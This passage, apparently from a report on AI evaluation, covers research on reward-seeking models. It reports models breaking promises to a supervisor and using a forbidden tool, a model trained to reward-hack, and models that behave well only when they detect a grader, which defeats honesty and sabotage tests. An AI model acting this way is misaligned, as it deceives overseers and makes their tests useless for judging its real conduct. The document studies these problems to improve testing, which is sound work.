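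$$\text{gap}=r_f(\text{grader prefers } f)-r_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

where $r_f$ is how often the model shows behaviour $f$, and the other authority always prefers the opposite of what the grader does.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not complete its coding task without that tool. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

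| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, but learning that it rewards honesty prevented most of the broken promises. If recognising an honesty test has a similar effect, an evaluator could record a rate of 9% for a model that normally breaks most of its promises.

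The effect extended beyond honesty to coding style. Across 14 coding tests, the late versions of o3 followed the grader's style preferences more than the early ones did, even when users or the company preferred something else. Their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so they had not become more obedient in general. The researchers also applied the method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

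To check their method, Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please the user, the grader or the company's leadership, and the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured on short programming tasks. This is good evidence that the method measures what it should. However, the o3 results come from a single run without safety training and do not describe the released model. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* but did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on the kind and amount of training.

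### Why more variety may not help

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps explain why. The developers of this model borrowed ideas from population genetics, and predicted how training would change behaviours from how common each one was beforehand and how well it was rewarded. In the training method they used, the model makes a group of attempts at a task, and the training strengthens each attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. A behaviour that appears in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts, with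 an average advantage of $\bar A$, gains

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar A$$

in the logarithm of its weight with each batch, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method. If the behaviour earns $g$ standard deviations more than the alternatives, $\bar A$ is $(1-\pi)g$. The gain per batch is then nine times as large when the behaviour appears in 10% of attempts as when it appears in 1%. A strategy can therefore remain rare for a long time and then spread quickly, which would fit the difference between the early and late versions of o3.

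Suppose a developer trains an agent on 10,000 batches, divided evenly among the environments. Two behaviours start out equally common and earn equal rewards wherever they work. One is a trick that works in a single environment, and the other is working out what the grader rewards, which helps in all of them. The trick gets 1,000 batches of reinforcement if there are 10 environments, but only 100 if there are 100 environments. The general strategy gets all 10,000 in both cases.

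Training on varied environments reduces ordinary overfitting, as extra game levels did in Procgen, because real skill works in every environment. But variety cannot favour skill over reward-seeking when both earn the same credit everywhere. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training cases where the right goal would lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail with a reward-seeker, because it earns full reward in every new case if it anticipates the grader correctly.

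A model that behaves well whenever it detects a grader will pass tests for honesty, sabotage and any other behaviour, as long as it detects the grader in each. Adding more kinds of test or choosing them at random doesn't solve this problem.

Capability tests are affected much less if the grader is sound. An agent that cares only about credit still has to repair the login fault to get any, so a wider range of tasks remains a good way to measure ability. To test behaviour, an evaluator also needs to vary what the agent believes about the grading, for example by running several versions of the same scenario, each with a different account of what the test measures. If the agent's behaviour changes with the account, its good behaviour in any one version is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

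### Training that carries over

Some training improves behaviour beyond the cases it covers. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. One model was trained only to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, but its own misbehaviour also fell to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

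Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, as one would expect if the model had learned how to act in a recognisable kind of scenario. A developer who looked only at the test score could have mistaken this narrow improvement for a general one. Advising someone else looks quite different from facing temptation, so whatever carried over from one to the other probably concerned the reasons for acting well more than the form of the test.

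The result is evidence against the idea that training for good conduct can only teach a model to pass particular tests. It doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because the fictional dilemmas and the audits were also tests, and a model that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being graded could have done well on both. Repeating the comparison with models that hold different beliefs about their graders would help show whether reward-seeking explains the result.

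Some evidence also comes from real use. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after incidents with it, and built new tests from the failures it had observed. The company found that improving the model's performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. But it also changed the model's training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the tests.

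Tests built from real incidents use tasks that agents meet at work, so they should also be harder to recognise than AISI's sabotage scenarios, where the task itself revealed the test. But after training a model on these incidents, a developer needs new incidents or records of real use to find out whether the model's behaviour has improved more generally.
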